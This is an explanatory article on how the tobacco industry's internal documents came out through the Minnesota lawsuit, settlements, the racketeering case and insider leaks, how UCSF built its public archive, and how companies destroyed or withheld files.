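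The companies had a fair point about the samples. Gehan released the Liggett documents on children after reading three, two of which were copies or amendments of proposed state laws that a law firm had sent to Liggett. Three documents are weak evidence about the rest of the category. But the companies had declined to help draw up the categories and had hardly used their chance to defend individual documents. For three of the five Liggett categories he released, though not the one on children, Gehan also recommended checking each document for relevance, and blacking out parts if necessary, before anyone used it at trial.

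The appeals courts mostly avoided deciding whether Fitzpatrick's method was proper. In January 1998 the Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled that the companies had waited too long to challenge it, and repeated this on March 17. It also found that their opportunity to argue for privilege had not been significantly limited. Two days later the state's supreme court temporarily blocked the release. *Minnesota Supreme Court blocks release of tobacco documents* (Stawicki, 1998) reported a Philip Morris lawyer's argument that the memos contained lawyers' views on the strengths and weaknesses of the case. On March 27 the supreme court turned the companies down. It called a line-by-line review "an impossibility", but said it was not deciding whether the method was proper, so the case is a weak precedent.

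The companies then asked the US Supreme Court to block the release. Justice Thomas refused on April 2, and the full court refused on April 6. Minnesota's lawyers received the documents the next day.

Imwinkelried and McCall (1999), in *Minnesota v. Philip Morris, Inc*, agreed with the result but thought that Gehan's reasoning could discourage companies from studying the safety of their products. They would have preferred a separate privilege for a company's critical research on itself, which the company would lose if it misled people by disclosing only part of the research. The tobacco companies would still have lost, because they had publicized favorable findings and hidden others. But a company that had made no such selective claims could have kept its research confidential, even if the research showed that its product was dangerous. Such secrecy would be hard to reconcile with the duty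 to warn that Fitzpatrick had emphasized.

### What the 39,000 documents contained

Some of the documents were plainly scientific. In the 1950s Alan Rodgman, a scientist at Reynolds, wrote a series of reports on the hazards of smoking. In its log, the company described one from 1955 as confidential information to help its lawyers give legal advice. The report was titled "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies", and nothing on the title page indicated that he had written it for lawyers.

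Ciresi and colleagues concede that these reports look fairly innocuous today, but believe that publishing them in the 1950s would have had dramatic consequences. This is hard to judge, since other scientists had already published studies linking smoking to cancer. The withheld reports are better evidence of how Reynolds used privilege than of what it knew. Rodgman's most damaging statement, written in 1962, was that the evidence against cigarette smoke was "overwhelming" and the evidence challenging it "scant", and Minnesota had obtained that document without overcoming any privilege.

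A memorandum by Reynolds's outside lawyers, Jones, Day, Reavis & Pogue, was more revealing. The lawyers had interviewed company scientists about how Reynolds handled its research. Claude Teague told them that the legal department had advised against circulating his 1953 survey of cancer research, and he believed that Henry Ramm, the general counsel, had wanted the copies collected and destroyed. In the mid-1960s, another scientist was identifying nitrosamines, which cause cancer, in smoke. The company told him to leave his results in his laboratory notebooks and not write a final report. According to the memorandum, when someone introduced Willard Bright, a former top scientist, as the company's senior scientist, he replied that Ramm was.

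These were memories, some decades old, and copies of Teague's survey survived. But the lawyers were preparing to defend Reynolds and had no reason to make its conduct look worse than it was.

At Philip Morris, William Dunn wrote in 1980 that the study of nicotine's effects on the brain was "where our attorneys least want us to be". He explained that the company's legal defense depended on not knowing of any link between smoking and disease, and that research treating nicotine as a drug might help the FDA regulate cigarettes. He expected the lawyers to insist on "a clandestine effort". Victor DeNoble, who joined the company that year, had already described the secrecy around his laboratory, and Dunn's memo gave the reasons for it. The lawyers' critical analysis of DeNoble's work was also among the 39,000 documents.

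Other papers cast doubt on Gehan's favorable view of the Council's grants. According to one, staff had at one time sent grant proposals they considered "dangerous" to a law firm before they went to the Council's scientific board, and some apparently never reached it. The most worrying subjects included the effects of nicotine on unborn rats and of smoking on human reproduction. Gehan had known that lawyers reviewed some nicotine proposals between 1978 and 1982, but the companies had told him the lawyers were giving antitrust advice.

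Ciresi and colleagues also quote a statement that screening let the Council "weed out potentially harmful grant applications". The statement comes from a summary, written by the industry's side, of what it expected plaintiffs to argue, so it is weaker evidence than a straightforward admission.

Two documents were about destroying files. In 1969 Murray Senkus, Reynolds's research director, told the legal department that if the company's defense required it, "we will promptly remove all such reports from our files". At a 1986 meeting, BAT's lawyers discussed a "spring clean" of loose papers at its research center. The chairman did not want BAT to be seen adopting a destruction policy only once lawsuits became likely.

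Neither document proves that anyone destroyed research. The Associated Press reported that when Ciresi introduced the Senkus memo at trial, no witness or document that day showed that Reynolds had removed the reports. David Bernick, a lawyer for the companies, pointed out that the documents in court had been preserved. He also doubted that anything in them would have made "a real-world difference" to smokers.

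The documents arrived after the companies had begun presenting their defense. McCallum, in *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, reported that Ciresi introduced one memo after another while cross-examining defense witnesses. The case settled a month later, before the jury reached a verdict.

The companies had to give the 39,000 documents to Bliley at the same time as to Minnesota, and Congress put nearly all of them online almost immediately. The court had released them only to the plaintiffs, and in 1999 the public still could not see them at the Minneapolis depository. Although Congress made the documents public, it had issued its subpoena because of the Minnesota rulings.

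### Why few insiders could have leaked them

Very few people could have copied this material. It was spread across the legal files of rival companies, and most of those who saw it were lawyers, who must keep their clients' secrets. A scientist such as Dunn could have described his own dealings with Philip Morris's lawyers, but he would not have seen what Reynolds's lawyers wrote about Teague.

Williams was an exception because he worked for a law firm, and he had already made part of the story public. His papers included David Hardy's warning about damaging admissions and J. Kendrick Wells's 1979 plan to protect research reports by sending them through lawyers. The *JAMA* articles had described lawyers' control of Brown & Williamson's science nearly two years before the May 1997 order. Gehan cited the Wells plan as evidence that lawyers had tried to create privileges, though he used a copy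 that Philip Morris had produced in the lawsuit.

The court process also left a record of what remained secret. The companies withheld up to about 190,000 documents, but anyone could search the logs at the Minneapolis depository to see when each was written and by whom. No such list exists for the papers Williams left in the boxes.

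## How the documents were opened to the public

Discovery gives documents only to the opposing lawyers. Minnesota's lawyers worked under a protective order, and Roberta Walburn told the Minnesota Historical Society that they could release a document only by attaching it to a motion. A few reporters in Minnesota and one in Los Angeles followed the case by reading those attachments. Exhibits shown at trial also became public, but according to Carrier they made up less than 2 percent of the documents. If the case had ended with only a payment, almost all of the 35 million pages would have stayed secret.

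### The national settlement that Minnesota refused

In the spring of 1997 Mike Moore and several other attorneys general were negotiating a single settlement for all the states. On June 20 they announced a $368.5 billion deal, which needed approval from Congress. It would have ended the state suits and given the companies immunity from future ones, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Minnesota set for tobacco industry trial*.

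Hubert Humphrey III, Minnesota's attorney general, refused to join. The day before the announcement, MPR News' *Minnesota tobacco settlement* (1997) reported that he wanted the negotiators to slow down. He said the companies hoped a quick agreement would keep them from having to release incriminating documents. The timing fits his explanation, because Fitzpatrick had found preliminary evidence of fraud six weeks earlier, and the companies were at risk of having to hand over their privileged papers.

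Michael Ciresi told the Minnesota Historical Society in 2024 that under the deal "the documents wouldn't be produced". He was speaking 27 years after the events, and he remembered the total as $467 billion, about $100 billion too high. Humphrey's criticism was milder. He called the deal's disclosure provisions "weak and uncertain", so the companies would presumably have had to release something. But Minnesota was still fighting for the privileged documents in 1997, and the deal would have ended that fight by ending the state's suit. Humphrey also thought the deal would weaken the FDA's authority over nicotine.

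Walburn, who opposed accepting the settlement, says almost every other state wanted to "take the money and run" and that perhaps two other attorneys general stood by Humphrey. The case for accepting was better than her phrase implies. The industry had almost never paid a plaintiff anything, and Minnesota's share would have been between $4 billion and $5 billion, more than twice the damages it was claiming. The state's governor, Arne Carlson, publicly criticized the decision to risk that money at trial. Most other states would have gone to trial less prepared than Minnesota.

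Ciresi's firm hired one Democratic and one Republican lobbyist to fight the deal in Congress. Congress began rewriting the deal but never passed it. Late in 1997 a mediator, Kenneth Feinberg, met Ciresi in Atlanta and asked how much money Minnesota wanted. Ciresi recalls replying, "we want the documents", and saying he would discuss money only after that.

### The two settlements of 1998

In March 1998, during the trial, the four largest US cigarette makers asked Fitzpatrick to open the Minnesota files. They said they were backing up a commitment their top executives had made to Congress (Los Angeles Times, 1998). Humphrey had called the request a public relations ploy, but he applauded the judge for granting it. The order excluded trade secrets and documents still in dispute over privilege.

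About six weeks before they settled, the companies had therefore accepted that most of the files would become public. This makes Humphrey's refusal in 1997 look a little less decisive than his lawyers suggest, although the companies made the offer only after failing to end his suit. The settlement added a fixed period of access and places where anyone could read the files.

The companies settled on May 8, 1998, for $6.6 billion. That was $1.9 billion more than Minnesota would have received from the national deal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Settles Minnesota Lawsuit for $6.6 Billion*. Industry analysts thought the companies paid so much because they feared the jury would award huge punitive damages. The companies also agreed to close the Council for Tobacco Research and to keep the depositories in Minneapolis and Guildford open to the public for ten years.

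At first, readers had to travel to one of these warehouses. In November 1998, the largest US cigarette makers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 other states, which required the companies to publish the documents on their own websites and keep adding more until 2010. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, BAT did not have to create a website because it was not a party to the agreement. Its documents remained on paper in Guildford.

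### The racketeering case

In 1999 the federal government sued the major cigarette companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law that Congress had written mainly against organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to defraud the public about the harm of smoking, the addictiveness of nicotine and the supposed benefits of "low tar" brands. (She is not the David Kessler who ran the FDA.)

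Sharon Eubanks, who led the case for the government, told Carrier, "It never would have happened if we didn't have those documents." Her view is plausible, though she may be giving the documents too much credit. The government also had testimony from former employees such as Victor DeNoble, but it had to prove a conspiracy among several companies over about fifty years, and a former employee could usually speak only about one company during the years he worked there.

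Under the racketeering law, the judge could order only measures that would "prevent and restrain" future violations. She found the companies were likely to go on deceiving the public, and one of her remedies was more disclosure. Until September 1, 2021, the companies had to publish the documents they produced in any US lawsuit about smoking and health, except privileged and confidential ones.

This extension nearly came too late, because the order had no force during the companies' appeals, which lasted almost four years. Their duties under the Minnesota settlement were due to end in 2008, and those under the Master Settlement Agreement in 2010. The government and several public health groups persuaded the companies to keep publishing until the appeals were over. In 2011 the court held that it had no jurisdiction over BAT under the racketeering law, so the order did not apply to BAT.

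That March the other companies asked to close the Minneapolis depository. They argued that it cost them $1 million a year, that few people used it, and that their websites made it unnecessary. UCSF's librarians then compared the depository's catalog with the websites' indexes and found more than 100,000 documents in Minneapolis that were not online. The companies, which had already conceded some discrepancies and said they would soon fix them, withdrew their request and put the missing documents online.

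The court also looked into a locked room at the depository. Under the Minnesota settlement, a company could move a document there from the public shelves if it believed the document was privileged, confidential or produced by mistake. The companies had moved more than 3,000 documents. After the government and the health groups began challenging these removals, over 2,300 went back on the shelves. Without the paper copies and their separate catalog, outsiders would have had little chance of noticing either problem.

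### The duties that remain in 2026

The depository closed to the public on August 31, 2021, and the duty to publish expired the next day. Carrier visited shortly before the closure and counted 28,455 boxes of paper documents, which were to be destroyed. The library's archivist reported in *Tobacco Document Depository Closes, but Access Remains Open at UCSF* (Tasker, 2021) that the Philip Morris and Reynolds websites would soon come down too.

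About 851 more boxes held documents that the companies claimed were privileged. Neither the public nor the depository's staff had ever had access to them. Judge Paul Friedman, who had taken over the racketeering case, listed the boxes in *USA v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). Brown & Williamson, whose files Merrell Williams had leaked, had the most, with 271. Reynolds had 136, Philip Morris 105 and BAT 97.

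Friedman considered returning the boxes to the companies, giving them to UCSF to keep under lock, or destroying them. UCSF had offered to take them, but he noted that its staff would have no authority to search them if a court needed something. In February 2022 he ordered the companies to keep the privileged and confidential papers returned to them for at least five years. Fitzpatrick's own case files were going to the Minnesota Historical Society, and Friedman wanted the public to see what was missing from them. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2022), he told the depository's staff to put a marker in the box wherever a company had withheld a document.

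As of 2026, the cigarette companies must still preserve these papers until at least early 2027, but they no longer have to publish the documents they produce in new lawsuits unless a court or settlement imposes that duty again.

States have also made Juul Labs open its documents. Juul is an e-cigarette maker in which Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, had bought a large stake. Minnesota's 2023 settlement with Juul and Altria requires them to set up a document depository and keep it open to the public for at least ten years, according to Courthouse News Service. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office confirmed in *Minnesota secures additional $2.5 million payment from JUUL* (2025) that both companies must publish their internal documents from the case.

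### How UCSF built its archive

UCSF's archive began with the leaked Brown & Williamson papers. In 2002 the library opened a much larger collection, now called Truth Tobacco Industry Documents. The American Legacy Foundation, which the Master Settlement Agreement had created and funded, paid for it. The companies had given about 40 million pages to the National Association of Attorneys General, which passed them on to the library. After that, UCSF's software regularly copied new documents from the company websites.

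This safeguard mattered because the companies controlled their own sites and had to maintain them only for a limited time. Before the sites closed, the librarians checked their records against the companies' indexes to make sure they had every document that had ever been public there. Glantz (2021) reported in *Tobacco documents* that a few items remained for the library to digitize. In 2011, as a result of the racketeering case, the companies agreed to pay $6.9 million over four years to improve the archive. UCSF used some of the money to index the people, organizations and brands mentioned in new documents.

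Published figures for the size of the collection range from 35 million to more than 100 million pages because they measure different things at different dates.

| Total | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 35 million pages | 1998 | all documents the defendants produced in Minnesota's suit |
| 70 million pages | 2009 | documents released under the Minnesota settlement and the Master Settlement Agreement |
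| 79 million pages in 13.7 million documents | December 2011 | UCSF's online tobacco archive |
| 92.6 million pages in 15.0 million documents | September 2021 | the same archive, when the duty to publish ended |
| 103.2 million pages in 17.7 million documents | November 2024 | the same archive, including 2.7 million Juul documents |

The figure of 70 million comes from *Open doorway to truth* (2009), which also counts nearly 20,000 other items, such as recordings. The 2011 total comes from Medical Xpress (2011), the 2021 total from Tasker, and the 2024 total from Glantz (2024), in *UCSF adds 117k Juul documents to Truth Tobacco documents Library*. A UCSF Library page still gives an older count of "over 14 million items".

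It is unclear whether Carrier's figure of 93 million pages counts only the paper in the Minneapolis warehouse, as he says. It matches UCSF's online total, which also includes BAT's papers from England. In 2014 the depository's staff estimated that about 25,000 boxes held 55 to 60 million pages. At that rate, the boxes Carrier saw would have held 63 to 68 million.

Excluding the Juul documents, the archive held 15.0 million documents in November 2024, almost exactly its total in September 2021, so nearly all of its growth in those three years came from Juul rather than the cigarette companies. By early 2026 it held 4.9 million Juul documents, as Glantz reported in *UCSF makes 60,000 more Juul documents public*. Adding the older documents brings the total to nearly 20 million, consistent with recent descriptions of the archive as holding more than 19 million.

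### The Juul documents

North Carolina's $40 million settlement with Juul in 2021 required an online document depository. The state put the University of North Carolina in charge of the $1 million project, and the university brought in UCSF. They finished in 2025 with nearly three million documents. Another two million came from a 2023 settlement with six states and the District of Columbia, according to Tasker's *UCSF Industry Documents Library 2025 Year in Review*. They include emails, reports from focus groups on flavors, investor reports and customer support tickets.

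The states suing Juul could copy Humphrey's terms and use a library that already had experience handling millions of files. The Juul papers also became public much sooner after they were written. Juul's e-cigarettes became popular in the late 2010s, and researchers were reading its internal marketing plans by 2024. By contrast, the report on the British scientists' 1958 visit had stayed secret for almost forty years.

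By July 2024 the documents had led to six publications, as Glantz noted in *UCSF releases 350k more Juul documents* (2024). One was an article by the health news site STAT, which reported that two New York University professors who had defended vaping had not disclosed their ties to Juul. Several journals then published clarifications. STAT could uncover these ties without anyone suing the professors or the journals because the states had required Juul to publish its correspondence along with its research.

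### What researchers found

Glantz counted 1,033 peer-reviewed papers, news stories, government reports and books based on the tobacco documents as of September 2021. Carrier gives a figure of more than 500 for peer-reviewed studies alone. About 16,000 people a month used the archive in 2011.

Some of these publications had little to do with Minnesota's claims. Monique Muggli, a researcher who spent years in the Minneapolis warehouse, joined a team that searched the documents on behalf of the World Health Organization (WHO) and found that tobacco companies had made extensive efforts to undermine it. WHO was then preparing the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, an international treaty that countries adopted in 2003. Walburn worked on the treaty for about a year after the trial and recalls that health officials and lawyers from many countries were reading the documents at the time.

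The papers in Guildford contained evidence about cigarette smuggling. In *Key to the Future*, Lee and Collin studied BAT's business in China, where high tariffs and other barriers kept out most legal imports of foreign cigarettes. They compared official import figures with BAT's sales records and found that the company sold far more cigarettes there than legal imports could explain. BAT staff called this trade "transit", "general trade" or "duty not paid". According to *The "Ultimate Prize" for Big Tobacco*, which discusses the study, the transit trade to China supplied a quarter of BAT Industries' profits.

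The evidence of smuggling became public because the court had made BAT hand over whole files, and the settlement opened all of them, including pages nobody had wanted for the trial. Minnesota's lawyers were not looking for smuggling, and a paralegal like Williams, sorting files for smokers' lawsuits, would have been unlikely to come across it. Researchers could hardly have measured the trade from public statistics, because smugglers do not report their sales.

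The archive has also complicated some of the claims that lawyers made from it. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* examines what Philip Morris's scientists wrote about addiction up to 2006. They consistently saw it as having several causes, and thought other factors were at least as important as nicotine's effects in keeping people smoking. Their view differs from the 1963 Yeaman memo, which describes the business simply as selling an addictive drug, but it does not excuse the company's public denials.

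The documents' effect on public health is much harder to measure than their use. Michael Cummings, a professor who has testified in more than 100 tobacco trials, told Carrier that smokers win about 75 percent of them. Before 1994 smokers almost never won, and the documents are probably a large part of the reason. Tasker credits research based on the archive with helping to save millions of lives. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 25.5 percent in 1994 to 13.7 percent in 2018. But higher taxes, smoke-free laws and the end of most cigarette advertising came in the same period, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the documents.

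### Working in Guildford

BAT ran its own depository at Guildford, and researchers found it much harder to use than the one in Minneapolis. The Minneapolis catalog listed individual documents. Visitors to Guildford could search only what *British American Tobacco and the "insidious impact of illicit trade" in cigarettes* calls a "crude index" of files, each of which could hold many unrelated papers. For that study, researchers looked for African place names, staff names and known code words for smuggling. Their first visits, between 1999 and 2001, turned up two key files. The same method produced 210 files for the study of China, and the researchers had to review them all.

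In 2002 UCSF received a grant to copy the whole depository and worked with the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine to do it. Glantz says they succeeded "despite BAT's best efforts to make it hard to do". From 2004 researchers could search the full text of the documents already copied, and by 2008 UCSF had added the collection to its main archive. So for at least six years after the Minnesota settlement, most people would have found the BAT documents nearly impossible to search, even though they were legally public.

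### Limits of the archive as evidence

The archive covers only companies sued in the United States, and not all of their affiliates. According to *"Efforts to Reprioritise the Agenda" in China*, few of the Chinese subsidiary's own papers are available because it was not a defendant, so researchers had to study this part of BAT mainly through what it sent to headquarters. Japan Tobacco, one of the world's largest cigarette companies, was outside the Master Settlement Agreement, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in China* lists the resulting lack of transparency among the company's advantages over its rivals. Researchers may find less evidence of misconduct at Japan Tobacco than at Philip Morris only because fewer of its documents are available.

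The record is also thinner for recent years. As of February 2014, the companies covered by the racketeering order had listed 328,000 documents dated between 2004 and 2013, and had marked almost 199,000, about 60 percent, as privileged or confidential. By then they had also adopted policies limiting what employees put in writing, with future lawsuits in mind. The archive is therefore much better evidence of what tobacco companies did in the 1970s than of what they have done since 2000.

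Even a complete file can show what a company tried to do without showing whether it worked. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration* examines how companies prepared for a scientific committee advising the FDA on less harmful tobacco products. The documents show that the companies' scientists, lawyers and executives coordinated closely on what to tell the committee. But the companies withheld many drafts of their presentations, and the study concludes that the documents could not prove that the presentations changed the committee's report.

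## What lawsuits missed and insiders revealed

A court cannot make a company produce documents that no longer exist, and it can act only if someone sues and it has jurisdiction over the company. The files released through the 1990s lawsuits also contain little about what the companies did later. Insiders have sometimes filled these gaps, though usually with far fewer documents.

### The missing Australian files

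Rolah McCabe started smoking at 12 and was dying of lung cancer at 51 when she sued BAT's Australian company in late 2001. Her lawyers received 844 documents, 788 of them advertisements, according to the Center for Public Integrity. In an earlier Australian suit, the lawyers for a plaintiff named Cremona had received 11,600 documents.

For the Cremona case, the company had put images of some 30,000 documents on computer discs, indexed them, summarized most of them, and rated each from 1 to 5 by how much it would hurt or help in court. According to *McCabe v British American Tobacco and its aftermath* (Liberman and Flintoff, 2019), at least one smoking suit was pending in Australia from November 1990 to March 1998, and the company forbade staff to destroy documents during that time. When the last suit ended, it lifted the ban and destroyed thousands of documents, along with the database. The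 company did not dispute that it had done this, or that it could still expect smokers to sue.

In March 2002 the trial judge, Geoffrey Eames, found that the company and its law firm, Clayton Utz, had subverted discovery to deny McCabe a fair trial. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *McCabe v. British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited* (2002), he struck out the company's defense, so the jury had only to decide how much she should receive. Striking out the defense was a much harsher penalty than the one in Minnesota, where the judge only told jurors that they could assume the worst about missing papers. The jury awarded McCabe A$687,560, making her the first person outside the United States to win a personal injury verdict against the industry.

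The Victorian Court of Appeal reversed the ruling that December, for reasons set out in Tobacco Control Laws' *British American Tobacco Australia Services Ltd v. Cowell* (2002). The judges agreed that the company had not complied with discovery but thought that striking out the defense went too far. They held that a court should intervene over documents destroyed before a suit began only if the destruction amounted to contempt or an attempt to pervert the course of justice, and McCabe's lawyers had alleged neither. The judges also preferred an innocent explanation of the company's policy, and held that Eames had relied on lawyers' papers that were still privileged. McCabe died before they ruled, and in October 2003 Australia's High Court refused to hear her daughter's appeal.

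By then Eames's judgment had made parts of the lawyers' papers public. The US government quoted some of them in 2002 when it used the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Letter of Request for International Judicial Assistance* to seek testimony from Andrew Foyle, an English lawyer for BAT. In a March 1990 memorandum, Foyle had told Clayton Utz to assume that the Australian company, then called W.D. & H.O. Wills, had received most of the sensitive documents from BAT's English tobacco business and had destroyed most of them, except for research reports. Notes from a 1992 conference call record a lawyer from Shook, Hardy & Bacon weighing the options for Wills's papers. "Pro is you get rid of them," he said. The "con" was that a court might punish Wills or order it to get other documents. Foyle warned on the same call that destroying the papers while a suit was pending would be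 contempt of court.

A lawsuit had therefore revealed the destruction before any insider spoke publicly, but it could not recover the papers. Some were copies of English documents, and Minnesota's lawyers may have obtained the originals from BAT. Wills's own papers about selling cigarettes to Australians in the 1960s, when McCabe started smoking, probably had no copies elsewhere.

### Fred Gulson's account of the policy

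Fred Gulson was company secretary and in-house lawyer at Wills in 1989 and 1990. He described the company's "Document Retention Policy" in an affidavit, which *The Age*, a Melbourne newspaper, reported in July 2003. He later testified in the American racketeering case.

Gulson said people commonly called the policy the "Document Destruction Policy". The written version told staff to destroy documents after set periods, whether they were helpful or harmful. He said BAT's lawyers told him that the real aim was to remove damaging documents, and that the written policy hid this aim in case a plaintiff obtained a copy. "The whole purpose was to keep evidence out of the courts," he testified. Staff were also to send some documents through lawyers so that the company could claim privilege for them, much as J. Kendrick Wells had proposed at Brown & Williamson in 1979.

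When Gulson arrived, BAT's head lawyer, Nicholas Cannar, assured him that the dangerous papers were gone or out of reach. Gulson then visited the company's research library and found reports on addiction and disease still on the shelves. Foyle's memorandum also said that the research reports had survived. But Gulson swore his affidavit in February 2003, 11 months after Eames had quoted the memorandum, so his account is not fully independent of it. He also could not remember any specific document, and he had left eight years before the 1998 destruction. His evidence was mainly useful for explaining the policy's purpose.

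In her 2006 ruling in the US racketeering case, Judge Gladys Kessler found Gulson credible and accepted his testimony in full. She concluded that BAT companies had destroyed documents and moved them between countries to keep evidence out of lawsuits. Her finding about the Australian policy was firmer than the Australian courts' findings.

Gulson came forward himself, but other witnesses were harder to reach. According to the US Department of Justice, the American court had to ask an English court to summon Foyle and an Australian court to take Cannar's testimony. In November 2004, an appeals court overturned Kessler's order for BAT to produce Foyle's memorandum, according to Legalbrief's *Tobacco giant does not have to hand over evidence* (2004).

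Gulson's evidence was also important in a New South Wales case that began as an asbestos claim. Alan Mowbray's widow had sued his employer, Brambles, over his lung cancer, and Brambles wanted BAT to share the cost because Mowbray had smoked its cigarettes. BAT claimed that parts of Gulson's evidence were privileged. In 2006 Judge Curtis ruled that, on the evidence so far, the company had adopted the policy for the purpose of fraud, which removed the privilege. He asked why the company had lawyers rather than scientists decide which research was worth keeping. BAT's lawyer had attacked Gulson's credibility but never suggested to him that he was lying, according to the High Court of Australia's *British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited v Laurie* (2011).

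Curtis ordered BAT to release thousands of documents, but the case settled first. When another widow, Claudia Laurie, sued BAT, the company asked for a different judge. A majority of the High Court of Australia agreed in February 2011. The court's summary, *British American Tobacco Australia Services Limited v Laurie & Ors* (2011), explains that Curtis had expressed such strong views that a reasonable observer might doubt his impartiality. An American appeals court had removed Sarokin from *Haines* over a similar concern. The High Court did not decide whether BAT's policy was fraudulent.

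### Christopher Dale and the law firm's internal review

Clayton Utz denied responsibility for the 1998 destruction of documents. On April 12, 2002, three weeks after Eames's ruling, its chief executive partner said in *Further statement on the Supreme Court Victoria Ruling* (2002) that the firm had not advised Wills on document policies after 1992. But the firm had also announced an internal review of its lawyers' conduct, which Christopher Dale, a partner who had not worked on the McCabe case, helped carry out.

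The firm appears to have dropped the review after BAT won its appeal (Parker, Le Mire and Mackay, 2017, *Lawyers, Confidentiality and Whistleblowing*). Dale's relationship with the firm had broken down by 2006. That September he discussed the review with the McCabe family's lawyer in front of a journalist, and later sent the lawyer documents from it. *The Sunday Age* published its first stories on October 29.

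The newspaper reported that the review had found serious professional misconduct by two partners. It said one had given evidence that was "potentially perjurious", and the other had written letters meant to frustrate discovery. The review concluded that this second partner apparently intended to exploit the fact that McCabe had only months to live. No court tested these conclusions.

Gulson knew about BAT's policy years before McCabe sued, but Dale's documents concerned McCabe's own case. Ordinary discovery would probably not have produced Dale's documents, because a law firm's review of its work for a client is likely to be privileged. Dale had not worked for BAT himself, but as a partner he owed all the firm's clients the same duty of confidentiality.

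BAT went to court to stop further use of the documents. The newspaper's owner agreed not to publish some of them. The McCabe family's lawyers wanted to use the documents to reopen the case, arguing that BAT had won its judgment by fraud, but that dispute ended in a confidential settlement in March 2011. Meanwhile, Victoria's attorney general had sent the documents to the state's public prosecutor. Clayton Utz filed a disciplinary complaint against Dale.

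No court has decided whether Dale was entitled to leak the documents. Parker and colleagues argue that a lawyer should be free to disclose a client's secrets where a court would lift privilege because of fraud, but only as a last resort. This would protect honest clients better than a general right to leak, though the lawyer would still have to predict the court's decision. Dale said he had acted from conscience and that the matter had gone "way beyond any sense of payback or revenge", which suggests his quarrel with the firm may have played some part at first.

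The appeal ruling in McCabe's case led to more lasting changes in Victoria's law. In 2006 the state made it a crime to deliberately destroy documents reasonably likely to be needed as evidence in a legal case. A second law let judges assume disputed facts against a party or strike out its defense when documents were missing, much as Eames had done.

### Destruction in Canada and the United States

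Compelled testimony also revealed possible motives for destroying files in Canada. In August 2002 a Justice Department lawyer questioned David Schechter, who had spent 26 years as a lawyer for a BAT subsidiary. He showed Schechter letters about getting rid of documents at Imperial Tobacco, BAT's Canadian affiliate. Maisonneuve's *Up in Smoke* (2010) reports that Schechter, after many evasive answers, admitted that one purpose could have been to protect Imperial in lawsuits. He thought it more likely that the company wanted to keep the papers from the Canadian government. Schechter had not volunteered any of this. Discovery can therefore still be useful after a company has destroyed its files, because the people involved may have to explain themselves under oath and letters about the destruction may survive.

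In October 1999, shortly after the racketeering case began, an American court ordered Philip Morris to preserve emails. But for at least two years afterwards, the company deleted every month any emails more than 60 days old. It discovered the problem in February 2002 but kept deleting through March, and didn't tell the court until June. Eleven managers and executives, including people who worked on marketing, research and public statements, had failed to follow a company rule that should have saved relevant messages.

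In July 2004 Judge Kessler ordered Philip Morris and its parent company to pay $2.75 million, or $250,000 for each of the 11, and barred those 11 from testifying. Her ruling, *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (US District Court for the District of Columbia), accuses the companies of "reckless disregard and gross indifference". The government had also asked her to assume that Philip Morris had marketed cigarettes to young people and manipulated nicotine. She refused because the assumption would have been out of proportion to the offense. Nobody knew what the emails contained, so she could not match the penalty to the harm.

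Researchers have to allow for these losses. In *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008) used about 1,000 documents to trace how cigarette companies coordinated their lobbying around the world. They warned that their account probably understated the scale of this coordination because companies had destroyed documents. Former employees cannot easily replace the lost documents because, like Gulson, they tend to remember a policy better than the contents of particular papers.

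### The bribery allegations in East Africa

In November 2015 the BBC program *Panorama* reported allegations that BAT had bribed officials in East Africa to weaken anti-smoking laws. Its main witness was Paul Hopkins, who had worked for BAT in Kenya for 13 years. According to City AM's *SFO closes investigation into British American Tobacco*, he said he began paying bribes after hearing that this was the cost of doing business in Africa. The program also cited internal documents he supplied. OCCRP's *UK Drops British American Tobacco Bribery Probe* (2021) names the countries as Burundi, the Comoros and Rwanda.

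BAT denied the allegations and told *Panorama* that it did not and would not tolerate corruption. Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major corruption, opened a formal investigation in August 2017, nearly two years after the broadcast (Reuters, 2021). It closed the case on January 15, 2021, and said the evidence did not meet the standard for prosecution, which requires a realistic prospect of conviction (Serious Fraud Office, *SFO closes British American Tobacco (BAT) Plc investigation*, 2021). BAT welcomed the decision in *SFO closes investigation into BAT* (2021).

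The outcome does not settle whether BAT paid bribes. Hopkins's account carries some weight because he was admitting to his own wrongdoing, but a jury might distrust a witness who had paid bribes. After what they called an extensive investigation, the prosecutors did not think they could win. They published only a short notice, so the public still knows much more about the allegations from the leak than from the official inquiry.

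*British American Tobacco and the "insidious impact of illicit trade" in cigarettes* had already used the Guildford files to examine smuggling across Africa. But BAT had produced those files for a lawsuit that ended in 1998, and the later racketeering order did not apply to the company, so an insider was the most likely source of newer documents about payments to African officials.

### Philip Morris International and Japan Tobacco

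In July 2017 Reuters published an investigation based on leaked files from Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States. The files described the company's campaign to weaken the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty by lobbying the governments that had joined it. The company replied that speaking with governments was an ordinary part of business in a regulated industry, and that internal emails about such contacts did not make them improper. This is a reasonable defense of lobbying in general, but the treaty tells governments to protect their health policies from the industry's commercial interests, so the public had good reason to want to know how the company was trying to influence those governments.

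*Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) studied another leak, of 24 documents about science from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, dated between 2012 and 2020. The company says that it conducts "transparent science", but the study argues that the documents suggest it was still exploiting science for profit. Twenty-four documents cannot show how common a practice was, especially when someone has selected them to leak, but they are valuable because they are recent. UCSF has added them to the archive that began with Merrell Williams's papers.

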